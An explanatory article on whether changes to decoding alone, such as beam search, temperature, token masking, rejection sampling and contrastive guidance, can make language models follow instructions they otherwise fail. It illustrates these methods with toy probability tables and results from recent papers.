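# Can changes to decoding alone fix a language model's failure to follow an instruction, and what would that show about latent capability?

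## What counts as changing only the decoding, and what counts as failing an instruction?

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses a series of these distributions to produce a finished text. When a chatbot ignores an instruction, the model's probabilities may have made a compliant answer very unlikely, or they may have made one reasonably likely while the decoder produced something else. In the second case, a different decoder might fix the failure without any change to the model, which would be some evidence that the model already had the ability. How strong that evidence is depends on what counts as decoding and on why the model failed to follow the instruction.

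Most models in use have been trained in several stages, and each stage changes the probabilities that a decoder works with. A base model has learned only to predict text. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) points out that this teaches a model plausible continuations but does not guarantee that it will do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's outputs with a reward and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

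### From probabilities to text

A model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplication. For a prompt x and a text y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1)).

Each factor comes from one next-token distribution, which the model computes from the prompt and everything written so far. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for use after training, present the standard decoders as different ways of exploiting this formula. A toy case makes the differences plain. Suppose that the prompt is "Greet the guest in French", that every answer is two tokens long, and that an imaginary model computes these probabilities:

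| First token | Probability | Second token | Probability | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.5 | there | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Hello | 0.5 | friend | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Hello | 0.5 | again | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Bonjour | 0.4 | madame | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Bonjour | 0.4 | monsieur | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Good | 0.1 | evening | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. It picks "Hello", then "there", and fails the instruction, although "Bonjour madame" is the most probable text in the table. Beam search keeps several candidate beginnings at each step. With a width of two, it keeps both "Hello" and "Bonjour" after the first step, extends both, and ranks "Bonjour madame" at 0.36 ahead of "Hello there" at 0.20, so the same model's output now follows the instruction.

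Plain sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the model greets the guest in French 40% of the time. Temperature sampling divides the model's raw scores (the logits) by a number before they become probabilities, which amounts to raising each probability to a power and rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 squares the first-step probabilities and gives "Hello" 0.60, "Bonjour" 0.38 and "Good" 0.02. A temperature of 2 takes square roots and gives 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. French becomes slightly less likely in both cases, because the lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token and the higher one shifts it towards the least likely. (Squaring the probabilities of whole texts, the idea behind power sampling, would instead raise the share of French to 58%.) Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and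 top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Setting k = 2 or p = 0.8 removes "Good" here and raises French to 44%.

Real distributions can have the same shape. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. About half the first-token probability was on tokens that begin the right answer, but it was split between "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). Greedy decoding therefore chose "Mos" (0.312), which begins a different answer.

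Finding the most probable whole text is infeasible for real models. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, so greedy decoding and beam search only approximate the answer. The most probable text may also be undesirable. Welleck and colleagues cite work on machine translation in which exact search often returned an empty text. They also borrow the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs.

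Changes to decoding matter more when the model spreads its probability more evenly across tokens. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, tested many decoders on Llama 2, a model family from 2023. On a set of short programming problems, the base model's score ranged from 7.8% to 21.2% depending on the decoder, while the chat-tuned model's ranged from 16.0% to 21.6%. The tuned model's distributions were much more concentrated, so decoders had fewer likely tokens to choose from. Reinforcement learning can concentrate them further. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, found that in a small reasoning model the top token typically held more than 90% of the probability and the top two more than 99%. In several recent models of this type, a higher temperature no longer raised the chance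 that at least one of several sampled answers was right, and sometimes lowered it.

### Four things one can change

Someone who wants a model to write "Bonjour" instead of "Hello" can reword the prompt, change the decoding, intervene in the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers during a computation), or change its weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines decoding, as most of the field does, as the procedures that turn output distributions into output text. This definition excludes training, prompt engineering and manipulation of the model's internal states.

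Activation steering resembles a change to decoding because it needs no training and acts while the model runs, but it changes the distributions the model computes. A decoder takes those distributions as given, even if it rescales them afterwards. The method in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computes the average change that an instruction makes to the activations, and adds it back as a "steering vector" during generation. With no instruction in the prompt, models met the requirement about 10% of the time, and steering raised this significantly.

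Outside users often cannot change how a model decodes. Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 returns an error if a developer sets temperature, top-k or top-p to anything but the default. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted an error message indicating that reasoning models do not return token probabilities. Welleck and colleagues noted this trend in 2024 and attributed it partly to security. Much of the research therefore uses models with public weights, for which anyone can write a decoder.

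### Borderline cases

Many methods called decoding use more than the model's distributions for one prompt, and what they add needs to be accounted for.

The simplest method is to fix the opening of the answer and let the model continue. Anthropic's documentation calls this prefill, and some of the company's models don't support it. If the answer starts with "Bonjour", the toy model continues in French every time. All the later tokens come from its ordinary distributions, but the person who typed "Bonjour" made the one choice the model got wrong. For a yes-or-no question, fixing the first word would supply the whole answer.

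Contrastive decoding can run the same model on a second prompt, for example the original without its instruction, and favour the tokens that the instruction made more likely. In Wang and colleagues' version, the decoder adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to z⁺, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores under the full prompt and the second prompt, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that without the words "in French" the toy model gives "Hello" 0.80, "Good" 0.15 and "Bonjour" 0.05. With α = 1, "Bonjour" rises from 0.40 to 0.89, and greedy decoding now picks it. The French still comes from the model, but a person has decided which words of the prompt are the instruction and how much weight to give them.

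Bringing in another model is a bigger step. DExperts, one of the methods in Welleck and colleagues' survey, multiplies the main model's probabilities by the ratio of an "expert" model's probabilities to an "anti-expert" model's, raised to a power. This leaves the main model's weights unchanged. But if the expert has had instruction tuning, it supplies the effects of the missing training, so success is weak evidence about what the main model could do alone.

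A verifier is anything outside the model that tells right outputs from wrong ones, and it supplies the standard of success. A language detector that discards English greetings makes a modest contribution, and would need two and a half draws from the toy model on average. For a hard mathematical problem, telling right from wrong may be most of the difficulty. The model can also check its own outputs. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) had models review their drafts for violations of higher-ranking instructions and rewrite them where necessary. Across three models, the stronger of their two monitors cut non-compliance with formatting and wording rules by 81 to 99%. This method uses no training or second model, but the review needs new prompts and a further pass, so it belongs with prompting at least as much as with decoding.

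Decoders that read intermediate layers fall outside the question because they need the model's internals. DoLa compares the scores at the last layer with those at an earlier one. Tan and colleagues' method mixes in distributions computed from late intermediate layers, and gained 0.61 percentage points in single-answer accuracy. *Attribution-Guided Decoding* (Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues, 2025) takes up to five probable tokens and traces each one back through the network to find which depends most on the instruction. With Llama 3.1, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 66.0% to 79.1%, while a separate score for answer quality fell from 81.3 to 73.2. All three methods leave the weights alone and only choose tokens, which may be all that matters to an engineer. But they give limited evidence about what the output probabilities contain, because the information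 that decides the choice comes from elsewhere in the model.

### What it is to fail, and why it happens

*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) defines an output as following an instruction if it meets every constraint in the instruction. Code can check hard constraints such as length or format, but soft ones such as style need a judge, often another language model. Requiring every constraint to be met is a strict standard. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 constraints at a time, all checkable by code. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Eight independent chances of 41% would give less than 0.1%, so the successes must cluster in particular models or prompts. A strict pass mark also counts near misses as failures, such as a text of 48 words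 where the prompt asked for 50.

Whether a model fails an instruction also depends on the decoder. The toy model always fails under greedy decoding, fails 60% of the time under plain sampling, and never fails under beam search.

A failure can have any of four causes, and changes to decoding don't help equally with all of them. One is that the instruction barely changes the model's output distributions, often because it is far back in the text. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's tests, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. Compliance fell from 61.7% to zero as the number of unrelated exchanges in the conversation grew from one to eight. When asked directly, the model could still detect the conflict almost perfectly. The effect varies a good deal. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM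 Agents* (2026), Qwen 3.5 397B's compliance with one prohibition fell from 60% at the fifth turn to 10% at the twenty-fifth, while the model nearly always followed other prohibitions. Contrasting the distributions with and without the instruction can do little when they are almost the same, because there is almost no difference to amplify. A reminder in the prompt looks more promising.

A model can also register an instruction but fail to follow it because a habit outweighs it. Farajidizaji and Raina asked models from one family to choose a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and counted only the questions that the model got right under normal instructions. On a reading test, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still gave the correct option 95.7% of the time, against 4.2% for the largest, with 27 billion. The decoder chose only among the four answer letters, so stray formatting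 cannot explain the result. But these answers do not show whether the instruction changed the small model's probabilities at all. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured such changes by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and forbidding that word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples where the word had been unlikely before the instruction, and in 44% where it had been very likely. In 40% of the failures under greedy decoding, the instruction had clearly lowered the word's probability, but not enough to prevent the failure. In 33% the probability had changed little, and in 27% the instruction had made the word more likely.

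Reweighting is a natural remedy for the 40%, where the instruction pushes in the right direction but too weakly. In the 27% where naming the word made it more likely, a decoder that amplified the instruction's effect would make the word even more likely. This evidence comes from one fairly small model and single-word answers, but larger models also have strong habits. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that can follow an unusual instruction but fall back on a familiar pattern of reasoning instead. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, a model wrote in its reasoning that the answer must not contain a certain access code, then included the access code when it translated the system's instructions into pseudocode, as the user had asked.

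A model can also fail because its first few tokens commit it to an answer that cannot follow the instruction. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers to certain questions with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When that first token was wrong, the model went on to give a false justification, which it could often recognise as false when shown it alone. Models that reason at length before answering need not commit so soon, but the problem is a general one. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives a programming example in which the decoder has already written "matrix_", a beginning with a probability of about 60%. The next token is then "rank" with a probability of 99.59%, which would complete the name of a function that is not valid there. A decoder that only forbids "rank" must finish the name with something the model considers very unlikely.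 A decoder that can go back and choose another beginning has a good chance of avoiding the problem, as do beam search and repeated sampling. Of the four causes of failure, early commitment is the one that changes to decoding are best suited to fix.

The last cause is that the knowledge or skill is missing. *Beyond Facts* (2025) reports that models often failed to write poems in which every line ends with a given letter, or sentences with a given number of words, and links this to their processing tokens rather than letters. *IFHierBench* (2026), a test with nested constraints, also found exact length in characters among the hardest demands, but its explanation is that models have probably had less practice with it, because a well-known set of automatic checks covers word counts but not character counts. Under either explanation, changing how the probabilities are used will not reliably make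 a model that cannot keep count produce a text of exactly 412 characters.

A verifier complicates this because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so enough draws will produce a compliant text by luck. That success is then due mostly to the verifier. Luck helps much less when there are only a few draws. Vasileva found that picking the best of five attempts, or having the model correct itself, let models handle only one or two more constraints before their success collapsed, and that planning the answer beforehand did not help.

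## Can filtering or constraining the output make a model obey?

In December 2024, a software company called Benchify was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed large numbers of random or malformed inputs to a program to see whether it crashes. Benchify did not want the tests to contain regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text (\d{4}, for example, matches any four digits), but the model kept using them. The system prompt worked well enough for Benchify's other requirements, but rewording it to get rid of the regular expressions made the model start ignoring those requirements. The company also tried having a second model rewrite the answers, but gave that up too.

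Adam Karvonen and the company Tilde Research then tried steering the model by changing its internal activations. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable things, such as the use of regular expressions, and shifting the activations along one of these features changes how often the corresponding thing appears. Tilde Research's *Sieve* compares several versions of autoencoder steering with ordinary steering vectors and with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that need labelled examples. After 200 generations per method, it reports "Pareto dominance" for the autoencoders, which means that no rival did better on one measure without doing worse on another. The autoencoders have to be trained first. Tilde Research's *sieve_coding*,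 a set for Llama 3.1 8B, took a billion tokens of code and about nine GPU-hours to train. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) counted the result among the relatively few demonstrations that sparse autoencoders help with a concrete task, and noted that each of these studies examined a single example.

Readers soon asked about a much simpler remedy called rejection sampling, in which a short script discards any draft of the code that contains a regular expression and has the model generate another. The team had not tested it. Karvonen said they had not considered it, but agreed that it was a strong baseline and expected it to do well.

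Filtering drafts might not be enough, partly because it can take many drafts to get one that passes. If a draft passes with probability p, the average number needed is 1/p. A single constraint that the model breaks 10% of the time requires only 1.11 drafts on average. With 20 such constraints, broken independently, a draft passes with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the average rises to 8.2 drafts. A method that cut each failure rate to 1% would bring this down to 1.2. If failures tend to occur together, the average would be lower than this calculation suggests. But an average failure rate can hide prompts on which the model almost never complies, and those would require a very large number of drafts.

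The other reason is that the model commits to an approach early. By the time it writes a line with a regular expression, the code above may lack the imports and variables that any alternative would need. Resampling the line then doesn't help, and the filter has to discard the whole block. One commenter suggested checking every 100 tokens or so, going back when a regular expression turned up, and inserting a code comment telling the model not to use one there. The team replied that this would still require a lot of resampling and that a useful comment would be hard to insert. In their tests, repeating the ban just before the model began to write had not helped.

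Nobody appears to have published the missing comparison since. *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* reports the nearest later test, which concerns JSON, a strict notation for data that other programs can read. Steering with sparse autoencoders produced valid JSON 24.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the model without steering. Producing a whole structure is a different task from avoiding one device, so this result doesn't settle the matter. So far, the autoencoders have beaten the methods they were tested against, which did not include the most obvious alternative.

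### Masking tokens instead of discarding texts

Constrained decoding applies the rule at each step, whereas rejection sampling checks only finished texts. Before drawing each token, the decoder sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. A token is forbidden if choosing it would leave no way to complete a legal text. The decoder needs only one pass, and any text it finishes is legal.

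This gives different results, although it looks like a faster way of doing the same thing. Suppose a model opens its answer with A (probability 0.9) or B (0.1), and a legal ending has probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| Opening | Probability of opening | Probability of a legal ending | Probability of the whole legal text | Share under rejection sampling | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
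| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

Legal texts have a total probability of 0.099, so rejection sampling needs about ten attempts for each text it accepts, and 91% of accepted texts open with B. The mask doesn't change the first token's probabilities, because both openings can still lead to a legal text. Masked decoding therefore opens with A 90% of the time and then forces an ending that had only a 1% chance after A under the model.

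In general, rejection sampling gives a legal text y the probability p(y)/Z, where Z is the total probability of all legal texts. Masking gives it p(y)/(Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T), where Z_t is the share of probability the mask leaves at step t. Z is the same for every text, but the product depends on the tokens chosen. In the example, the product is 0.01 for the text that opens with A and 0.9 for the other, so masking multiplies the first text's probability by 100 and raises the second's by only 11%. *AdapTrack* holds that two legal texts should keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the model. Masking violates this standard by changing a ratio of 1 to 10 into 9 to 1.

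This distortion occurs even with a simple model. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, under a grammar in which a string that starts with 0 can only continue with 0. Seventeen strings are legal, so 00000 should appear one time in 17. Under a mask it appears half the time, because the model starts half its strings with 0 and the mask then allows only one continuation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to the decoder keeping a beginning even if the most likely texts that start that way are errors.

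### Repairing the distortion

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the mask omits the probability that a text continued from a given token will turn out legal. Multiplying each token's own probability by this one corrects the bias exactly. In the example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so B opens 91% of texts, as it does under rejection sampling. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the paper's algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that every permitted beginning will end well, and lowers its estimates as samples run into dead ends. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can take thousands of samples before its estimates start to converge. That paper instead uses a Markov chain, which moves from one legal text to another and accepts or rejects each move by a rule that makes the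 proportions correct in the long run.

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many drafts in parallel, weights each by the share of its probability that the mask kept, and periodically copies the high-weight drafts and drops the low-weight ones. With 100 drafts of the example, about 90 open with A and 10 with B. After the ending, each A draft has a weight of 0.01 and each B draft 0.9, so the totals are 0.9 and 9, and B again gets 91%. But with only five drafts, there is a 59% chance that none opens with B, and reweighting can't add an opening that no draft contains.

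These corrections are useful in the kind of work Benchify was doing. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) had models write starting inputs for a fuzzer, which mutates them to reach as much of a program's code as it can in an hour. For programs that read JSON, the fuzzer reached about 12% more lines of code with inputs from the paper's corrected sampler than with inputs from plain masking. Both methods were meant to produce only valid inputs, but they differed in how closely they kept to the model's own distribution.

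### Does a required format make answers worse?

Most masks in practical use enforce a format. Engineers disagree about whether this lowers the quality of the answers, partly because they conflate the request for a format, which is in the prompt, with the mask, which is in the decoder. *The Format Tax* (2026) separates the two by keeping the prompt fixed and switching only the mask. Accuracy fell from 61.5% with free-form answers to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and to 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. The mask raised compliance with the format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

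Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, came to a similar view after testing eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt and expected format were the same, masking matched or beat free decoding. They also prove that masking never makes a legal text less likely, because it divides the text's probability by Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T, which is never more than 1. The right answer, if legal, is therefore at least as likely as it was without masking.

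This is compatible with the distortion described above, because the comparison here is with free decoding, while the distortion is relative to rejection sampling. In the toy example, suppose the right answer is the legal text that opens with B. Free decoding produces it 9% of the time, masking produces it 10% of the time, and rejection sampling with enough attempts produces it 91% of the time.

The proof also requires that the mask permit the right answer and that the reasoning before the answer be the same with and without the mask. These conditions often fail in practice.

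*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mask can make results worse if it rejects valid programs. The mask enforced TypeScript's type rules but also rejected some valid programs, such as those that refer to a function defined further down. With CodeLlama-34B at a temperature of 0.1, it raised the share of programs that compiled from 92.6% to 94.9%, but the share that passed their tests fell from 50.3% to 46.5%. With Qwen-2.5-32B both shares fell, and the share that passed their tests dropped from 82.3% to 72.3%. When the mask blocked the program a model was likely to write, the model produced improbable text instead and sometimes ran out of tokens or time. In a separate experiment on syntax, a mask that allowed every valid program improved results by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with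 2 billion.

The second condition may explain a result that seems to contradict *The Format Tax*. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the effects of requesting and enforcing JSON on 200 school mathematics problems, with the models' separate thinking stage turned off. Requesting JSON had little effect or even helped. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. A grammar that applies from the first token may prevent a model from working out the answer before giving it. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) supports this explanation. When the constraint started too early and cut the reasoning short, accuracy on problems from the same collection fell by more than 30%. Letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer avoided the loss and still produced a valid format every time.

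The effect of constrained decoding also depends on the model. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that base models often gained from it, while instruction-tuned models often did worse on generation tasks. The effect may be minor for stronger models. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) found no causal effect of structured output on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was even more resilient. An engineer can therefore guarantee a format with little loss in performance, provided that the mask is complete and is applied after the reasoning.

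### Instructions that are a matter of degree

A filter or a mask needs a rule that separates allowed texts from disallowed ones. An instruction like "Make this slightly more formal" gives no such rule, so the usual substitute is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers, scores each one and keeps the best.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) tested this on requests to rewrite a text. They used formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1, and measured the distance between the scores a user asked for and the scores of the rewrite. Part of that distance comes from side effects, which are changes in something the user wanted left alone. For example, models asked to make a text harder to read also tended to make it more formal.

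Keeping the best of four answers from Llama 3.1 8B gave a median error of 0.404, slightly better than the 0.429 from a single answer by the much stronger GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely, and doubling the number of answers never lowered the median error by more than 0.031. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, keeping the best of 128 answers reduced the average error from 0.300 to 0.210, but the measure of side effects fell only from 0.147 to 0.121. The starting figure of 0.147 understates the problem, because the model had returned the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects. Reinforcement learning reduced the error to 0.119 with one answer per request, but it did not remove the side effects either.

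This test was ideal for best-of-N because it used the same formulas to choose an answer and to grade it. For an instruction such as "sound warmer", the judge would usually be another model, and choosing the highest-scoring of many answers tends to select ones that the judge overrates.

### Instructions to be random

A filter that checks one output at a time cannot detect some failures to follow an instruction. If a user asks for the flip of a fair coin, "heads" is a valid answer, and a bias shows only over many calls. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When the prompt ruled out 42, the most common answer became 37. When asked to flip a coin, the model answered heads 85% of the time. Changing the requested probabilities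 changed the model's answer but did not make it sample in those proportions. When told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls, and when the two probabilities were swapped, its answer moved to B.

Raising the temperature within the range OpenAI's interface allows can't produce a 70 to 30 split on some of these tasks. The top two tokens had scores 14 units apart, which means odds of about 1.2 million to one. A temperature T changes the odds to e^(14/T), so a 70 to 30 split needs a T of about 16.5, and the interface's maximum is 2. Someone with full control of the decoder could mask everything except A and B and set T to 16.5, but they would have to know the right split to calculate that temperature. They could then just as easily draw the letter with a random number generator and paste it in, and the output would follow the instruction with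 no contribution from the model.

A model can describe a distribution more accurately than it can sample from it. When Jang and colleagues asked for the distribution itself, written out as probabilities, the average error was 0.03, against 0.52 for one draw per call, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. An outside program can then supply the randomness by drawing from the probabilities the model writes out. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) divides the work differently, by having the model accept or reject proposed coin flips. In one case from its logs, a model was asked for a 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise a 0. It correctly assigned three of the numbers from 1 to 4 to the first outcome and one to the second, but it had no source of randomness and simply picked a number from the first group.

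Much of this problem comes from training after the base model. In Jang and colleagues' tests of OLMo-2, a model family with a fully public training process, the error grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 after reinforcement learning. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 usable pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the tuned model chose numbers less uniformly in every pair. Some control remains, since *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* found that several open models could make their choices more or less predictable on request. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to sample from the distributions they state, which changes the weights rather than the decoding.

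### What obedience under a mask is evidence of

Even a program that picks tokens at random would write valid JSON behind a JSON mask, so a masked model's obedience is no evidence about the model. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for a model with fewer than three billion parameters, producing the required structure can be a substantial part of the task. Its concern is "wrong answer, valid schema" output, which a downstream program will accept without raising an error.

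When a mask restricts a model's output, the evidence of the model's ability is in the choices the mask leaves open. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the strictest mask allowed only four-letter answers. Such constraints raised accuracy by up to 17.4% across their letter tasks, partly because a person had told the decoder how long the answer should be. But a random generator behind the same mask would be right about once in 457,000 attempts, so the 60 to 90% that most of the models scored must come from the models themselves. If the mask had allowed only "yes" or "no", the random generator would have scored 50%.

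The number of drafts that rejection sampling discards shows how likely the model was to obey without help. Masking does not show this directly, but a decoder can record the share of probability that survives the mask at each step and multiply the shares together for each text. The average of these products over many masked texts estimates the total probability of a legal text under the unmasked model. In the example with A and B, that probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, the same figure that rejection sampling gives.

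Benchify's rule against regular expressions was easy to check, but it was also easy to satisfy, since even an empty file would comply. Measuring whether the tests that passed the filter still found bugs would have been a better way to judge what its model could do.

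## Can a decoder make the model give the instruction more weight?

Unlike masks and filters, contrastive decoding needs only the instruction. It suits failures in which the instruction affects the model's predictions, but less than a habit does. The usual test is MemoTrap, a set of prompts that ask for a familiar saying with an unfamiliar last word. In an example from *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), the prompt asks for a quote ending in "early" and gives its opening words, "Better late than". With ordinary decoding, the model continued with "never".

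As in the earlier example with "Bonjour", a contrastive decoder runs the model on both the full prompt and a comparison prompt without the instruction. It gives each possible next token the score

p(with)^g ÷ p(without)^(g − 1),

where p(with) and p(without) are the token's probabilities under the two prompts. This equals p(with) × (p(with) ÷ p(without))^(g − 1). A g of 1 therefore gives ordinary decoding, and a larger g gives the ratio more weight. (The α in the earlier example is g − 1.) Suppose that an imaginary model computes these probabilities for the word after "Better late than":

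| Next word | With the instruction | Without it | Ratio | Score at g = 1.5 | Score at g = 2 | Score at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| early | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.89 | 4.0 | 32,000 |
| earlier | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100,000 |

Ordinary greedy decoding picks "never". The instruction makes "early" 20 times as likely, but "early" starts so far behind that "never" is still more likely. At g = 1.5, "early" scores higher, 0.89 to 0.60. The odds of "never" over "early" are 95 to 1 without the instruction and 3.5 to 1 with it, which is 27 times lower. Each increase of 1 in g divides the odds by 27 again, so "early" overtakes "never" once g passes about 1.38.

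If g is above about 4.3, "earlier" gets the highest score, which breaks the instruction. Both prompts make this word very unlikely, but it has the highest ratio in the table, and at that g the ratio outweighs the low probability. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a few of them can easily have extreme ratios for no good reason.

### Evidence that the instruction registered

The ratio of 20 is evidence that the instruction influenced the model, even though the model's answer didn't follow it. If the instruction had had no effect on the probabilities, every ratio would have been 1.

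But a high ratio does not show that the model understood the request, because a word can become more likely simply by appearing in the prompt, as some of the forbidden words did in Rana's tests. Lee, Park and Lim (2026) avoided this problem in *Two Views, Two Strengths*. They gave six models questions with a passage that contradicted a fact the models had memorised, then changed only the sentence "Answer the question using the passage", replacing it with its opposite. Neither sentence contains the answer, so a mention cannot explain the effect. The change shifted the odds between the passage's answer and the memorised one by a factor of about 4 in the least sensitive model and about 4,400 in the most sensitive, so all six models were sensitive to the instruction to some degree. Swapping the passage for an unrelated one had a much larger effect, typically about seven times as large on a logarithmic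 scale.

### The first tests

The formula comes from image generation, where an earlier method used a separate classifier to estimate whether a picture matched its caption. Classifier-free guidance gets this estimate from the generator itself. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to text using Bayes' rule, by which p(with) ÷ p(without) is proportional to the probability that the instruction preceded the text. The text "Better late than early", for example, is some evidence that somebody asked for it, and g sets how much this evidence counts. The derivation applies to whole texts, so a decoder that rescales the scores at every token only approximates it, for much the same reason that masking distorts the proportions of legal texts.

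Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot, with 25 system prompts. They contrasted each prompt with the chatbot's default, for example "write a sad response" with "write an appropriate response". In a blind comparison at guidance strength g = 3, voters judged the guided answer better at following the system prompt 75% of the time. Its relevance to the user's question did not drop until g reached 4. However, the 611 votes were spread across six values of g, so the 75% figure is based on only about a hundred votes.

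Shi and colleagues called their version context-aware decoding, because they also used it to make models rely on documents in the prompt. On MemoTrap, with g = 2 and greedy decoding, it raised the accuracy of two base models, LLaMA-13B from 23.8% to 57.1% and LLaMA-30B from 25.8% to 50.6%. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5, with 11 billion parameters, rose from 82.0% to 88.7%. Within OPT, another family of base models, larger models gained more, and the researchers suggest that larger models rely more on what they have memorised.

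*Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a comparison prompt with a deliberately bad instruction instead of no instruction. The most successful bad instruction was "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked". The method subtracts a fraction ε of the comparison scores from the ordinary ones, which under greedy decoding is equivalent to setting g to 1/(1 − ε). The usual ε was 0.3, or a g of 1.43. In a test with no instruction in the comparison prompt, results got worse when ε rose above 0.4, or a g of 1.67.

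On 119 unfamiliar tasks, Kim and colleagues measured how closely answers overlapped with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Contrastive decoding raised the three-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct model's score only from 45.4 to 46.7, and Alpaca-7B's from 23.6 to 31.4. Alpaca's score rose almost as much, to 31.2, when the comparison prompt left out the instruction. Putting two worked examples in the prompt raised Alpaca's score to 37.1 without contrastive decoding and 38.8 with it. For Alpaca, a better prompt could therefore provide most of the gain from contrastive decoding.

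### Newer models gain less

Instruction-tuned models of 2024 and 2025 have less room for improvement on MemoTrap. Lee and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and ordinary sampling produced the requested ending 66.0% of the time. Contrasting the model's predictions with those it made without the instruction in the prompt raised this to 69.1%.

A better comparison prompt roughly doubled the gain. Leaving out the instruction removes both the requested word and the information that the quote must end in a particular way. Lee and colleagues instead kept the instruction and replaced only the requested word, using an ending from another example. Accuracy rose to 72.0%, though more than a quarter of the answers still had the wrong ending. Using the memorised ending, such as "never", in the comparison prompt gave 72.7%, which was not a statistically clear improvement,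 so nobody needs to know in advance which wrong ending the model will produce.

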